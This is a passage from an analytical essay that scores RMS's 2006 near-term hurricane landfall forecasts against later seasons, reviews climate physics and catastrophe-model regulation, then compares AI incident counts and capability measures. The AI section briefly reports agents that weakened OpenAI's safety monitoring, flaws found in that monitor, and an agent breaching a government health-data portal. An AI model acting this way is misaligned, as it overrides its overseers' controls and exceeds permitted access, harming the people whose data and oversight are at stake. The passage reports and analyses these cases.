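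Muir-Wood was right that two years were too few to judge the forecast. Two seasons in a row without a major landfall have a 27% chance at the long-term rate and a 17% chance at the RMS rate, so they favour the long-term rate by only 1.6 to 1. But his five-year average was a poor defence because it included 2004 and 2005, the seasons that had prompted RMS to raise the rate and so could not also test it.

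In January 2011, after the five years were up, RMS objected to how Clark had framed the question. It told PropertyCasualty360 that the models estimated the annual number of landfalls to expect "on average, over many five-year periods", not the number in a particular five-year period.

This defence is half right. A forecast of 4.5 major landfalls is an average, so a count of zero does not contradict it. But we can still score the forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, which is how the 1.1% above was calculated. A forecaster who keeps giving low probabilities to what happens is doing badly, even if each outcome was possible.

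RMS's claim about many five-year periods also has a problem. The average over many periods of every kind is the long-term rate, which RMS had rejected, so the claim must refer to many periods that begin in conditions like those of 2006. The record since 1900 contains few of these. RMS also replaced its forecast every year. Pielke noted that a newer forecast with a different rate contradicted the original for the years both covered, so a critic could not be sure which one RMS wanted people to score.

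Pielke (2010), in *82 billion prediction*, urged RMS to stop forecasting landfalls and let each client decide which view of the future to put into the model. That would have removed the appearance of a conflict of interest at RMS. But clients would still have had to pick a landfall rate, usually knowing less about hurricanes than RMS did, and insurers had their own reasons to want a high or low rate.

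### How long a fair test would take

The same arithmetic gives the time needed to tell the two rates apart. If k major hurricanes make landfall in T years, the odds in favour of 0.90 a year over 0.66 are

(0.90 / 0.66)^k × e^(−0.24 × T)

where 0.24 is the difference between the rates. Each major landfall multiplies the odds for the higher rate by 1.36, and each year that passes multiplies them by 0.79. With no landfalls in five years, the result is 0.30, which is the 3.3 to 1 against the forecast.

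Suppose that the true rate is 0.66. It is easiest to add up the evidence with natural logarithms, because multiplying odds then becomes addition. The logarithm of 1.36 is 0.310, so an average year changes the logarithm of the odds by

0.66 × 0.310 − 0.24 = −0.035

To reach odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, the total has to reach the natural logarithm of 20, which is 3.0. That takes about 85 years. If the true rate is 0.90, an average year adds 0.039, and it takes about 77 years. Eighty years is therefore a reasonable round figure, but even after that long, the odds would fall short of 20 to 1 about half the time by chance.

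The evidence can accumulate faster. Twelve and a half years without a major landfall would bring it to 20 to 1, and the run that ended in 2017 was nearly that long. But nobody can count on such a run, and one major landfall cancels more than a year of the evidence from it.

Clark (2009), in *A Review of the Performance of Near Term Hurricane Models*, warned that reporting figures to two decimal places makes people forget how rough the models are. In this case, settling the first decimal place would take most of a century, and the climate would probably change in the meantime. Forecasters of AI risk have far less time, because developers replace their systems every year or so.

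### Where to start the clock

David Smith of EQECAT made the best point on the modellers' side when he told PropertyCasualty360 that "choosing where to start the clock is critical". Hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010. By those figures, the 2004 and 2005 seasons accounted for about $90 billion of the $105 billion lost over the longer period.

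A start in 2004 is unfair for the reason that Muir-Wood's average was, but the seasons since 2010 are a legitimate test of whether the higher rate described the period better. Applying the formula to different windows gives these results:

| Seasons | Major landfalls | Expected at 0.66 a year | Expected at 0.90 a year | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 to 1 for 0.90 |
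| 2006–2010 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 1 for 0.66 |
| 2006–2016 | 0 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 14 to 1 for 0.66 |
| 2017–2024 | 10 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 3.3 to 1 for 0.90 |
| 2006–2026 | 10 | 13.9 | 18.9 | 7 to 1 for 0.66 |

The storms of 2017 to 2024 favor the higher rate, 0.90, by almost exactly the margin by which the original test favored 0.66. If the first five years refuted 0.90, these eight years would refute 0.66 equally well, but neither period is a refutation. The result for 2017 to 2024 also depends on how Irma and Milton are classified. With both storms at the lower categories in NOAA's main table, the odds for 0.90 fall to 1.8 to 1.

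The later window is also a less fair test than the first. RMS fixed the years 2006 to 2010 in advance, but the window from 2017 to 2024 starts with the season that ended the gap and stops just before a season with no landfalls. RMS also did not forecast 0.90 for those years. The 2005 panel expected the Atlantic to stay busy for at least 10 to 15 years, but its landfall rates covered only five years, and the 2008 panel had already lowered the rate for major hurricanes to 0.8.

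Splitting the years from 2006 into blocks of five avoids choosing the dates by their results. The four blocks up to 2025 had 0, 0, 5 and 5 major landfalls. The long-term rate was closer to the count in the first two blocks, and the RMS rate was closer in the last two. The full 21 seasons favour the long-term rate by 7 to 1. That ratio is the best single summary of whether the RMS rate of 0.90 would have served as a standing estimate. If a review upgraded Isaias, making it the eleventh major landfall, the ratio would fall to 5 to 1.

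Pielke, in *US Hurricanes 2025 in Review* (2025), still found no upward trend since 1900 in either landfalls or major landfalls, and described the long gap in major landfalls as perhaps the most remarkable feature of the record. If major landfalls occurred at a constant rate of 0.66 a year, the chance of a gap of eleven or more seasons somewhere between 1900 and 2026 would be only about 4%. The burst of 2004 and 2005, just before the gap, was about as unlikely. The landfall rate may well rise and fall, as RMS believed, without anyone being able to predict which way it will go.

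### The guaranteed winner

Pielke illustrated his warning about competing forecasts with a fraud he called the "guaranteed winner scam". A swindler writes to 65,536 people, telling half of them that one team will win the weekend's football match and the other half that its opponent will. The next week he writes only to the 32,768 who received the correct prediction, and splits them again. After eight weeks, 256 people have received eight correct predictions and may pay well for the ninth.

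The same thing can happen without any hurricane forecaster being dishonest. The 20 models that RMS researchers had published predicted between about 1.56 and 2.43 landfalls a year for 2007 to 2012. The actual average was 1.17, so the lowest model was the most accurate. With the same 20 rates, it was also the most accurate for 2013 to 2018, when the average was 1.33. A client who then adopted it would have had the worst of the 20 for 2019 to 2024, when 2.83 hurricanes a year struck the coast.

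Pielke described the temptation to trust a model with a winning streak as the "hot hand" fallacy, after the belief that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again. In this example the streak came from chance, or at least from conditions that did not last. All three outcomes fell outside the range of the 20 models, because a six-year average varies by about 0.53 landfalls a year through luck alone, and the models' range was only 0.87.

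A likelihood-ratio comparison can account for the number of competing models. Suppose someone gives the historical average a 50% chance of being the best guide and divides the other 50% equally among 20 models, so that each has 2.5%. If later data favor one model over the average by 20 to 1, multiplying its 2.5% by 20 only brings it level with the average. For the model to end up ahead by 20 to 1, the data would have to favor it by 400 to 1, which would take about 160 years for rates as far apart as 0.66 and 0.90.

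The argument discounts a model that someone picks out after the results are in. It does not apply to a forecast that a company publishes beforehand as its single best estimate, a limit Pielke did not stress. RMS published such a forecast in March 2006, so its first forecast deserves a full score, and would have deserved full credit had it succeeded. The argument applies better to AIR's later practice of selling two catalogues side by side, because one was always likely to fit the next few seasons better than the other.

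### The Atlantic and the coast

The panel's forecast for the whole Atlantic is easier to test, because many more hurricanes form than reach the United States. The panel expected 3.9 major hurricanes a year, against an average of 2.7 since 1950. Because these rates are high and far apart, it takes about 14 years of data to reach odds of 20 to 1 favoring one rate over the other, compared with 80 years for landfalls.

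From 2006 to 2010 the Atlantic had 16 major hurricanes, or 3.2 a year. The panel's rate implied about 19.5 and the older average about 13.5, and a count of 16 is almost equally likely under either. The 21 seasons from 2006 to 2026 had 67, also 3.2 a year. The Atlantic stayed busier than its average since 1950, but by less than half as much as the four scientists had forecast.

The larger miss was at the coast, where none of the 16 major hurricanes made landfall at that strength. RMS had used a conversion rate of 27% to check the panel's figure. If each storm had that chance of making a major landfall, the chance that none would was 0.73^16, or about 0.7%. At the 1995 to 2005 rate of 22%, it was about 2%. The run continued through 2016, reaching 30 Atlantic major hurricanes without a major landfall. From 2017 to 2024, 10 of 32 made landfall as major hurricanes, or 31%. None of the five in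 2025 and 2026 did.

A steady conversion rate does not fit this pattern well. Ten of the 67 major hurricanes made landfall as major hurricanes. If all 67 had been equally likely to do so, the chance that none of the first 30 would be among the ten is about 1 in 700. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because storms in the same season often follow similar tracks and because the long gap prompted the test. Still, it is better evidence of a changing conversion rate than anything available in 2009, when Coughlin and colleagues looked for a change and found none. The 2005 panel had left out the question of where the storms would go.

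## Physical evidence and the climate-adjusted models now in use

Storm counts can show that hurricane activity changed, but not why or whether the change will last. Climate physics can help with both questions because it connects hurricanes to sea temperature, wind and moisture. It also gives forecasters some idea of how each part of the hazard should respond to conditions nobody has yet recorded.

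### What warming should change

The simplest prediction is that hurricanes will drop more rain. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so two degrees should add about 14% (1.07² − 1) to the rain a storm can drop. Simulations of a world 2°C warmer give the same average increase, according to *Global Warming and Hurricanes* (last revised in 2024), a research review by Tom Knutson, who sat on the first two RMS panels. Storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane's winds push ashore, should also reach further inland because it starts from a higher sea level.

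| Feature | Expected effect of warming | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding from storm surge | Higher, if the storms themselves do not change | No rating, but human activity is very likely the main cause of sea-level rise since 1971 |
| Rainfall near the storm's centre | 6–22% more at 2°C | Medium to high |
| Average strength | 1–10% more at 2°C | Medium to high |
| Share of storms reaching category 4 or 5 | Higher | Medium to high |
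| Number of category 4 and 5 storms in the Atlantic | Possibly higher | Low |
| Total number of Atlantic storms | Lower in most simulations | Uncertain |
| Share of Atlantic storms reaching the United States | Possibly higher | No consensus |

A World Meteorological Organization team gave the medium-to-high confidence ratings, which are for hurricanes worldwide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) generally rated the same projections as high confidence.

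Storms may therefore become fewer but stronger. One set of NOAA simulations has about 25% fewer Atlantic storms late this century, with peak winds about 5% stronger. The power of wind grows with the cube of its speed, so each storm would be about 16% more powerful (1.05³ = 1.16). If storms lasted as long as they do now, their combined power would still fall by 13% (0.75 × 1.16 = 0.87). An insurer cares more about the few strongest storms, and the simulations disagree about those. When Knutson and colleagues ran ten climate models separately, three produced a significant increase in category 4 and 5 storms and four produced at least a slight decrease.

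Measurements fit the prediction of stronger storms better than any prediction about their number. A 2026 paper cited by The Invading Sea, a Florida environmental news site, found that the winds of major hurricanes worldwide strengthened by 8.8 miles per hour between 1982 and 2023. *Are "moderate" hurricanes getting squeezed out of the North Atlantic?* (Done and St. George, 2026) notes that four of the five Atlantic hurricanes of 2025 reached category 4 or 5, though five storms are too few to establish a trend. Knutson finds no strong evidence of a century-long rise in American landfalls, major or otherwise. The share of Atlantic hurricanes that become major has risen since 1980, but the 1970s and 1980s were unusually quiet, so a trend measured from then looks steeper than the long-term one.

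Confirming the physics from hurricane counts would take a long time. Knutson cites an estimate that even if the number of category 4 and 5 Atlantic hurricanes were rising by 10% a decade, scientists would need several decades to detect a human influence.

The effect of warming on losses is smaller than the adjustments insurers argued over in 2006. *Increase in insurance losses caused by North Atlantic hurricanes*, a study in *Communications Earth & Environment*, combined insurance data with simulated storms. It estimated that stronger winds and heavier rain would raise losses by 5–15% at 2°C of warming and by 10–30% at 4°C, compared with 1950–2022. RMS had raised expected losses in the Southeast by 40% in a single update. Much of that increase came from expecting more landfalls, the part of the hazard that is hardest to predict from physics.

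### Why the Atlantic became busier

Researchers still disagree about why the Atlantic was quiet from about 1970 to 1994 and busy afterwards. Some emphasise a natural cycle in which the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north, speeds up and slows down over decades. In simulations, the resulting changes in ocean temperature also change wind shear, the difference between winds near the surface and winds higher up. Strong shear tilts and weakens hurricanes.

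Other researchers emphasise aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and come largely from burning coal and oil. Aerosol pollution from North America and Europe cooled the Atlantic until clean-air laws reduced emissions. Simulations at NOAA and the UK Met Office suggest that this reduction, along with volcanic eruptions, explains part of the rise in Atlantic storms since the 1970s. In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC had medium confidence that the fall in aerosols contributed, but did not estimate by how much.

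Greenhouse gases also warm the Atlantic, but the same simulations project fewer Atlantic storms over the coming century as greenhouse warming outweighs the effect of cleaner air. Attributing the recent rise to aerosols therefore gives no reason to expect it to continue indefinitely.

The explanations imply different uses of the old record. If the cycle is natural, quiet decades will return, and the whole record since 1900 is a fair guide to the long run. If pollution caused the quiet decades, they are unlikely to recur, and a forecaster should leave them out. With the RMS figures, the record from 1900 to 2005 contains about 70 major landfalls, of which about 12.5 came in the 25 quiet years. Without those years the rate is

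(70 − 12.5) / 81 = 0.71

a year, or 8% above the long-term rate of 0.66. The same calculation for all hurricanes gives a 9% rise. Even if aerosols caused the entire lull, then, removing it from the record would justify less than a quarter of the 36% increase in major landfalls that RMS adopted.

Better simulations may not settle the dispute soon. Researchers judge how much of a change is natural by comparing it with the natural swings in their climate models. Knutson cites evidence that the modeled swings are too small, which would lead researchers to attribute too much of the change to human causes. Deposits left by ancient storms also suggest that hurricanes near the Bahamas were more frequent between about 1300 and 1850 than since, so large changes can occur without industrial pollution.

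### Why warm water need not bring more landfalls

Kerry Emanuel, another member of the RMS panels, found in 2007 that the total power of Atlantic hurricanes had closely followed the temperature of the tropical Atlantic. If that relationship held in the warmer ocean that climate models project for 2100, hurricane power would increase by about 300%. But hurricane power also follows relative temperature, meaning how much warmer the tropical Atlantic is than the tropics as a whole. Projections based on relative temperature give only a modest change, because the other tropical oceans should warm by about as much as the Atlantic.

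Both relationships fit the past well, so the hurricane record alone could not show which would hold in a warmer world. Physics supports the one based on relative temperature. When the Pacific and Indian Oceans warm, they heat the upper air across the tropics, which makes the air over the Atlantic more stable. They also strengthen the wind shear over the Atlantic. Both effects hinder hurricanes. No climate model that Knutson's group analysed shows hurricane power rising as steeply as the other relationship implies.

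RMS explained in 2017 that when the Atlantic is warm, the area of warm water where hurricanes develop expands east towards Africa. Storms that start further east are more likely to curve north before they reach Florida, and may instead threaten the northeastern states and Canada. This could help explain why none of the 30 major Atlantic hurricanes from 2006 to 2016 struck the United States while at major hurricane strength.

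The mechanism does not settle the matter. Lloyd's' *Hurricanes and long-term climate variability* (2014) concluded that busier warm periods were likely to bring more landfalls, with differences between regions. Two more recent modelling studies project that greenhouse warming will increase the share of storms that reach the United States. In the study Knutson led, storms form closer to the coast and the westerly winds that steer them out to sea weaken. A warm phase of the Atlantic differs from a century of global warming, so the mechanism and these projections could both be right, but neither gives an insurer a reliable landfall rate for the next five years.

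### A decadal forecast for insurers

Climate models can also forecast several years ahead if researchers start them from the current state of the ocean. Lockwood, Dunstone and colleagues (2023), in *A Decadal Climate Service for Insurance*, tested whether such forecasts could help insurers. The researchers, most of whom worked at the UK Met Office, developed the service with the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson.

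For each November from 1960 to 2018, they ran four climate models ten times each from slightly different starting conditions, with each run covering the following ten years. These retrospective forecasts, or hindcasts, show what the models would have predicted at the time. The team calculated relative temperature for the first five hurricane seasons of each forecast, then used past data to convert that figure into hurricane activity and damage in the United States, rather than counting simulated hurricanes.

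Activity here means accumulated cyclone energy, the sum of the squared wind speeds of all storms over their lifetimes. Before fitting the relationship for damage, the researchers removed Hurricanes Andrew and Katrina, because a single storm of that size can obscure any pattern. They then added such disasters back at random, at a rate of two every 60 years.

The hindcasts predicted five-year activity well, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and observed values, or 0.72 when the team left the forecast years out of the fitting. Assuming that the next five years would resemble the last five gave a correlation of only 0.42. The method correctly identified 23 of the 28 periods with above-average activity and raised three false alarms in the other 28. It did less well on damage, with 21 correct and nine false alarms. The correlation for the number of landfalls was only 0.47.

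Those results are less impressive than they look, partly because the periods overlap. Only about 11 of the 56 five-year periods share no years, and much of the variation among the periods comes from the long quiet spell and the busy period that followed. The models also received the actual levels of greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanic dust up to 2014, including the effects of Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption, which a forecaster in 1990 could not have known about.

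Lockwood and colleagues identified a further problem themselves. The models must predict relative temperature, and relative temperature must then track hurricane activity. The first correlation was 0.67 and the second 0.70. If the forecast works only through relative temperature, the overall correlation should be

0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47

and not 0.77. The difference came partly from 2014–2018, when the models forecast too warm an Atlantic while hurricanes were more active than the observed temperatures implied. The two errors cancelled, and the forecast looked accurate. The same calculation lowers the correlation for damage from 0.70 to 0.31.

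The team's real forecast, made from model runs started in November 2019, gave a 95% chance of above-average activity in 2020–2024. According to the Global Ocean Observing System's *Impressive accuracy in multi-year Met Office hurricane predictions*, the activity index averaged 145 up to 2023, against a forecast of 150. Damage had reached $260 billion, already above the middle estimate of $240 billion for all five years. The 2024 season was also busy, with 11 hurricanes, five of them major.

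The forecast was good, but its direction was easy to get right. Lui (2026) reports that 2024 was the ninth above-average season in a row, so four of the five seasons before the forecast were also busy, and anyone who expected that to continue would have been right. Compared with a forecast of even odds, its likelihood ratio was only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 to 0.50). Its advantage should show when the Atlantic next changes phase, which is also when an insurer would most need it.

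### How the commercial forecasts changed

RMS, now part of Moody's, took a more statistical approach after it stopped using expert panels. Its 13 models, described earlier, fall into three groups, each based on a different theory. One group looks for shifts between busy and quiet phases, and another predicts landfalls from sea temperatures. The third attributes the quiet 1970s and 1980s to aerosols and assumes that those aerosols will not return.

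In 2017 this method gave a five-year forecast below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1% for all hurricanes and 6% for major ones. After four quiet Atlantic seasons from 2012 to 2015, the phase-shift models indicated a new, calmer period. The other two groups of models did not indicate one, because the water was still warm. The forecast stayed above the long-term rate in the Northeast, where RMS expected the storms that curve north to strike.

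If the long-term rate is 0.66 major landfalls a year, a 6% reduction implies about 3.1 over 2017–2021. Six occurred, and a Poisson process at the forecast rate would produce six or more only 9% of the time. The first RMS forecast had been too high for the quiet years after 2006, and this one was too low for the busy years after 2016. Waters (2021), in *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*, explains that RMS then raised its forecast for 2021–2025 in every region, largely because of new data from 2019 and 2020. Five major hurricanes made landfall in 2021–2025, so the increase was at least in the right direction. A method that follows recent seasons works while a phase of hurricane activity lasts, but it adjusts late when the phase changes.

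AIR's criticism was broader. InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling* describes a paper in which AIR objected to projecting hurricane risk from sea temperatures and called the resulting volatility "a disservice to model users". RMS replied that its method used more than sea temperatures and that, over the previous 50 years, it would have predicted five-year activity better than the long-term average. That comparison favours RMS because the company had weighted its models by their performance on the same history. But RMS also fairly pointed out that catalogues built only from past warm years, such as AIR's, cannot account for a change of phase or conditions outside the record.

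The main firms still differ in how they represent the present climate. Moody's offers both a long-term and a medium-term rate, and its Version 25, released in June 2025, has new simulated storms for each (Mixides, 2025, *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*). In *2025 North Atlantic Hurricane Season*, Moody's judged that the warm phase that began in 1995 had not ended. Verisk now sells the models of AIR, which traditionally offered a long-term catalogue with an optional warm-ocean version, under its own name. Karen Clark & Company (KCC), whose founder had criticised the near-term models, now sells its own model. For the version that Florida reviewed in 2025, KCC added the events of 2022 and 2023 to its historical storm catalogue (Florida Commission, 2025, *KCC Professional Team Report*).

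### What regulators accept

Insurance Journal reported that by 2025 Florida accepted models from seven organisations, including Moody's, Verisk and KCC. The list also included the public university model that the Commission had not yet certified in 2007. In a letter to Moody's, Martin (2025), the Commission's acting chair, confirmed that insurers could use Version 25 in residential rate filings until November 2027. Waters notes that some states require a historical view of storm rates in such filings. South Carolina, for example, bans near-term versions.

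Florida has since set out how a model may depart from the historical record. The Florida Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lets a modeller start from the official storm list, an adjusted version of it, or a "Model Climate-Adjusted Hurricane Set". The modeller has to justify the choice from current scientific literature and show how any climate adjustment changes the number of Florida landfalls. A climate-adjusted model also needs landfall rates with and without the adjustment, so reviewers can see its effect. In 2007, reviewers could not verify how RMS arrived at its five-year rate.

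State law also bars insurers from altering an accepted model's results in a rate filing, so they can't make their own additions, such as the 41% Allstate once added for the "climate cycle". Five of the Commission's twelve seats, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics, were vacant in November 2025 and still vacant in May 2026. The professional team that examines the models includes meteorologists and statisticians, but the vacancies leave the Commission itself with less expertise to judge disputed adjustments.

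A modeller would find it hard to justify a large increase in landfalls under these standards, because the landfall record is flat and climate simulations give conflicting results. The evidence for stronger storms is better. The best-supported changes are heavier rain and higher surge, but these mostly affect flood losses, and Florida reviews flood models under separate standards.

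## AI incidents, capability tests and controlled trials

Hurricane modellers had long records of how many storms occurred in the Atlantic and how many reached the coast, and much of their dispute was about the link between the two. Similarly, some organisations count the harm AI has already caused, and others measure what AI systems can do. Researchers have also run a few experiments on the link between capability and harm, giving AI tools to some people and not to others and comparing the results.

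### What the incident records count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases that contributors and editors assemble, mostly from news reports. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that it holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including self-driving car crashes and biased hiring software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find news stories about AI incidents and hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. Both mostly count what journalists cover, so they miss cases such as a fraud that the victim never traces to AI.

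Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* took 233 incidents for 2024 from the database, 56% more than for 2023. The number recorded in a year is a product of three things:

incidents recorded = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harm that reaches the record

Very different changes in harm per use can produce the same 56% growth:

| Uses of AI | Share reported | Harm per use | Incidents recorded |
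|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | up 56% | × 1.56 |
| × 1.2 | × 1.3 | unchanged | × 1.56 |
| × 2 | unchanged | down 22% | × 1.56 |
| × 3.2 | unchanged | down 51% | × 1.56 |

The 3.2 in the last row is the growth factor for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies in 2024, excluding Google's Gemini, from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. It is a rough guide to use, because prices change and many cases in the database, such as the car crashes, involve other companies. But if use grew roughly as fast as revenue in 2024, harm per use probably fell that year even though the count rose.

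Insurers use house counts to correct old hurricane losses. The equivalent for AI would be the number of tasks that systems carry out, by type. The companies that run the systems hold most of that information.

The companies' own disclosures have a different weakness, because their counts may depend on how thoroughly a company searches and what it publishes. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. Agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched that period more thoroughly. A month later, Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, listed a California lawsuit against OpenAI concerning 80 loss-of-control incidents.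 The larger number could reflect a broader definition, later cases or cases OpenAI had not published.

Someone also has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). ABC News reported that on October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Weaker monitoring makes an agent's later actions less likely to be recorded.

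Storm counts had the same problem before satellites, when ships and aircraft missed short-lived storms far out at sea. But weather services improved their coverage over decades, and researchers could estimate how many storms the older methods had missed. Coverage of AI incidents can change within months, when a company extends its monitoring or decides to publish.

Incident records are more reliable as proof that something can happen than as a measure of how often it does. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data in June and that the government learned of it only in September. One such case is enough to refute a claim that agents never do this, but it is very weak evidence of how often they do.

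### How researchers measure capability

Capability is easier to measure than harm, because a researcher can set every system the same tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a large set of tasks, originally in software, to skilled people and records how long each task takes them, or estimates the time if the task is too long to test. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

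chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty by human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

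METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by more than ten in a year instead of about three. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

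The estimates get less precise as models improve, because few of the tasks are long enough for the models to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the recent pace. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but the newest values and the older ones now come from different tests.

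Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into a single scale so that it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which was above the earlier trend and 5 points ahead of the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later.

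High scores did not fully carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. METR found a similar gap in tasks that call for judgment when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap exists partly because developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check them.

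Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. Naam also found that task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The gap is partly a result of comparing estimates for tidy tasks with messy work that people chose for other reasons. Even so, if the ratio is near 30, a benchmark task length of one working week corresponds to a little over an hour of real research work.

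### Signs of a break in the trend

RMS and its critics argued for years over whether the hurricane rate had jumped in 1995. Forecasters now face the same question about the rate of AI progress, with better data but much less time to study it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, from a straight line to ones that steepen, to four measures of capability and scored each curve on data left out of the fitting. Jewson and Penzer had tested break years in the hurricane record in much the same way. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

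METR found evidence of a later break at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, ending on October 29, 2026, where they reviewed internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

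The main published evidence that AI capabilities are improving faster is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which excludes an unchanged pace. The landfall record from 1900 to 2005, by contrast, could not exclude an unchanged hurricane rate. A change in pace is easier to detect in AI capabilities because each model is scored on many benchmarks, while a hurricane season brings one or two landfalls.

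The interval covers only chance variation, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

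The measured pace also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. Anthropic's fit supports that reading for the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, scored only about 1 point above it. The faster pace becomes clear only when models that Anthropic has not released are added. Outsiders who forecast from public releases therefore rely on a record that lags behind the systems companies use internally.

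METR based its confidence on more than these scores, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw the evidence, unlike Florida's reviewers of the RMS forecast, but readers of the report can't check METR's reasoning.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's contribution to Anthropic's research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

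Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the pace of capability growth. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the chance that AI caused only part of the speed-up.

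Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to get 4 times as much done to double progress and 9 times as much to triple it. New ideas also become harder to find as a field advances, which raised Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

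That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the required gain depends heavily on how much labour contributes, which nobody has measured well. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, the required gain is 2.5^(1/0.6), or about 4.6, when labour contributes 60% instead of half, and about 21 when it contributes 30%.

If METR is right about the cause, this break is different in kind from anything in the hurricane dispute, because each AI model may help its developer build the next one sooner, whereas one hurricane does not raise the rate of later ones. If so, a forecaster cannot wait for the new rate to settle and average over it, as RMS hoped to do over five years.

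Rapid change also makes it harder to apply rules that depend on measurements. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In August 2026 the company judged the catastrophic risk from its July models to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees about the risk but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on observed results.

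### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

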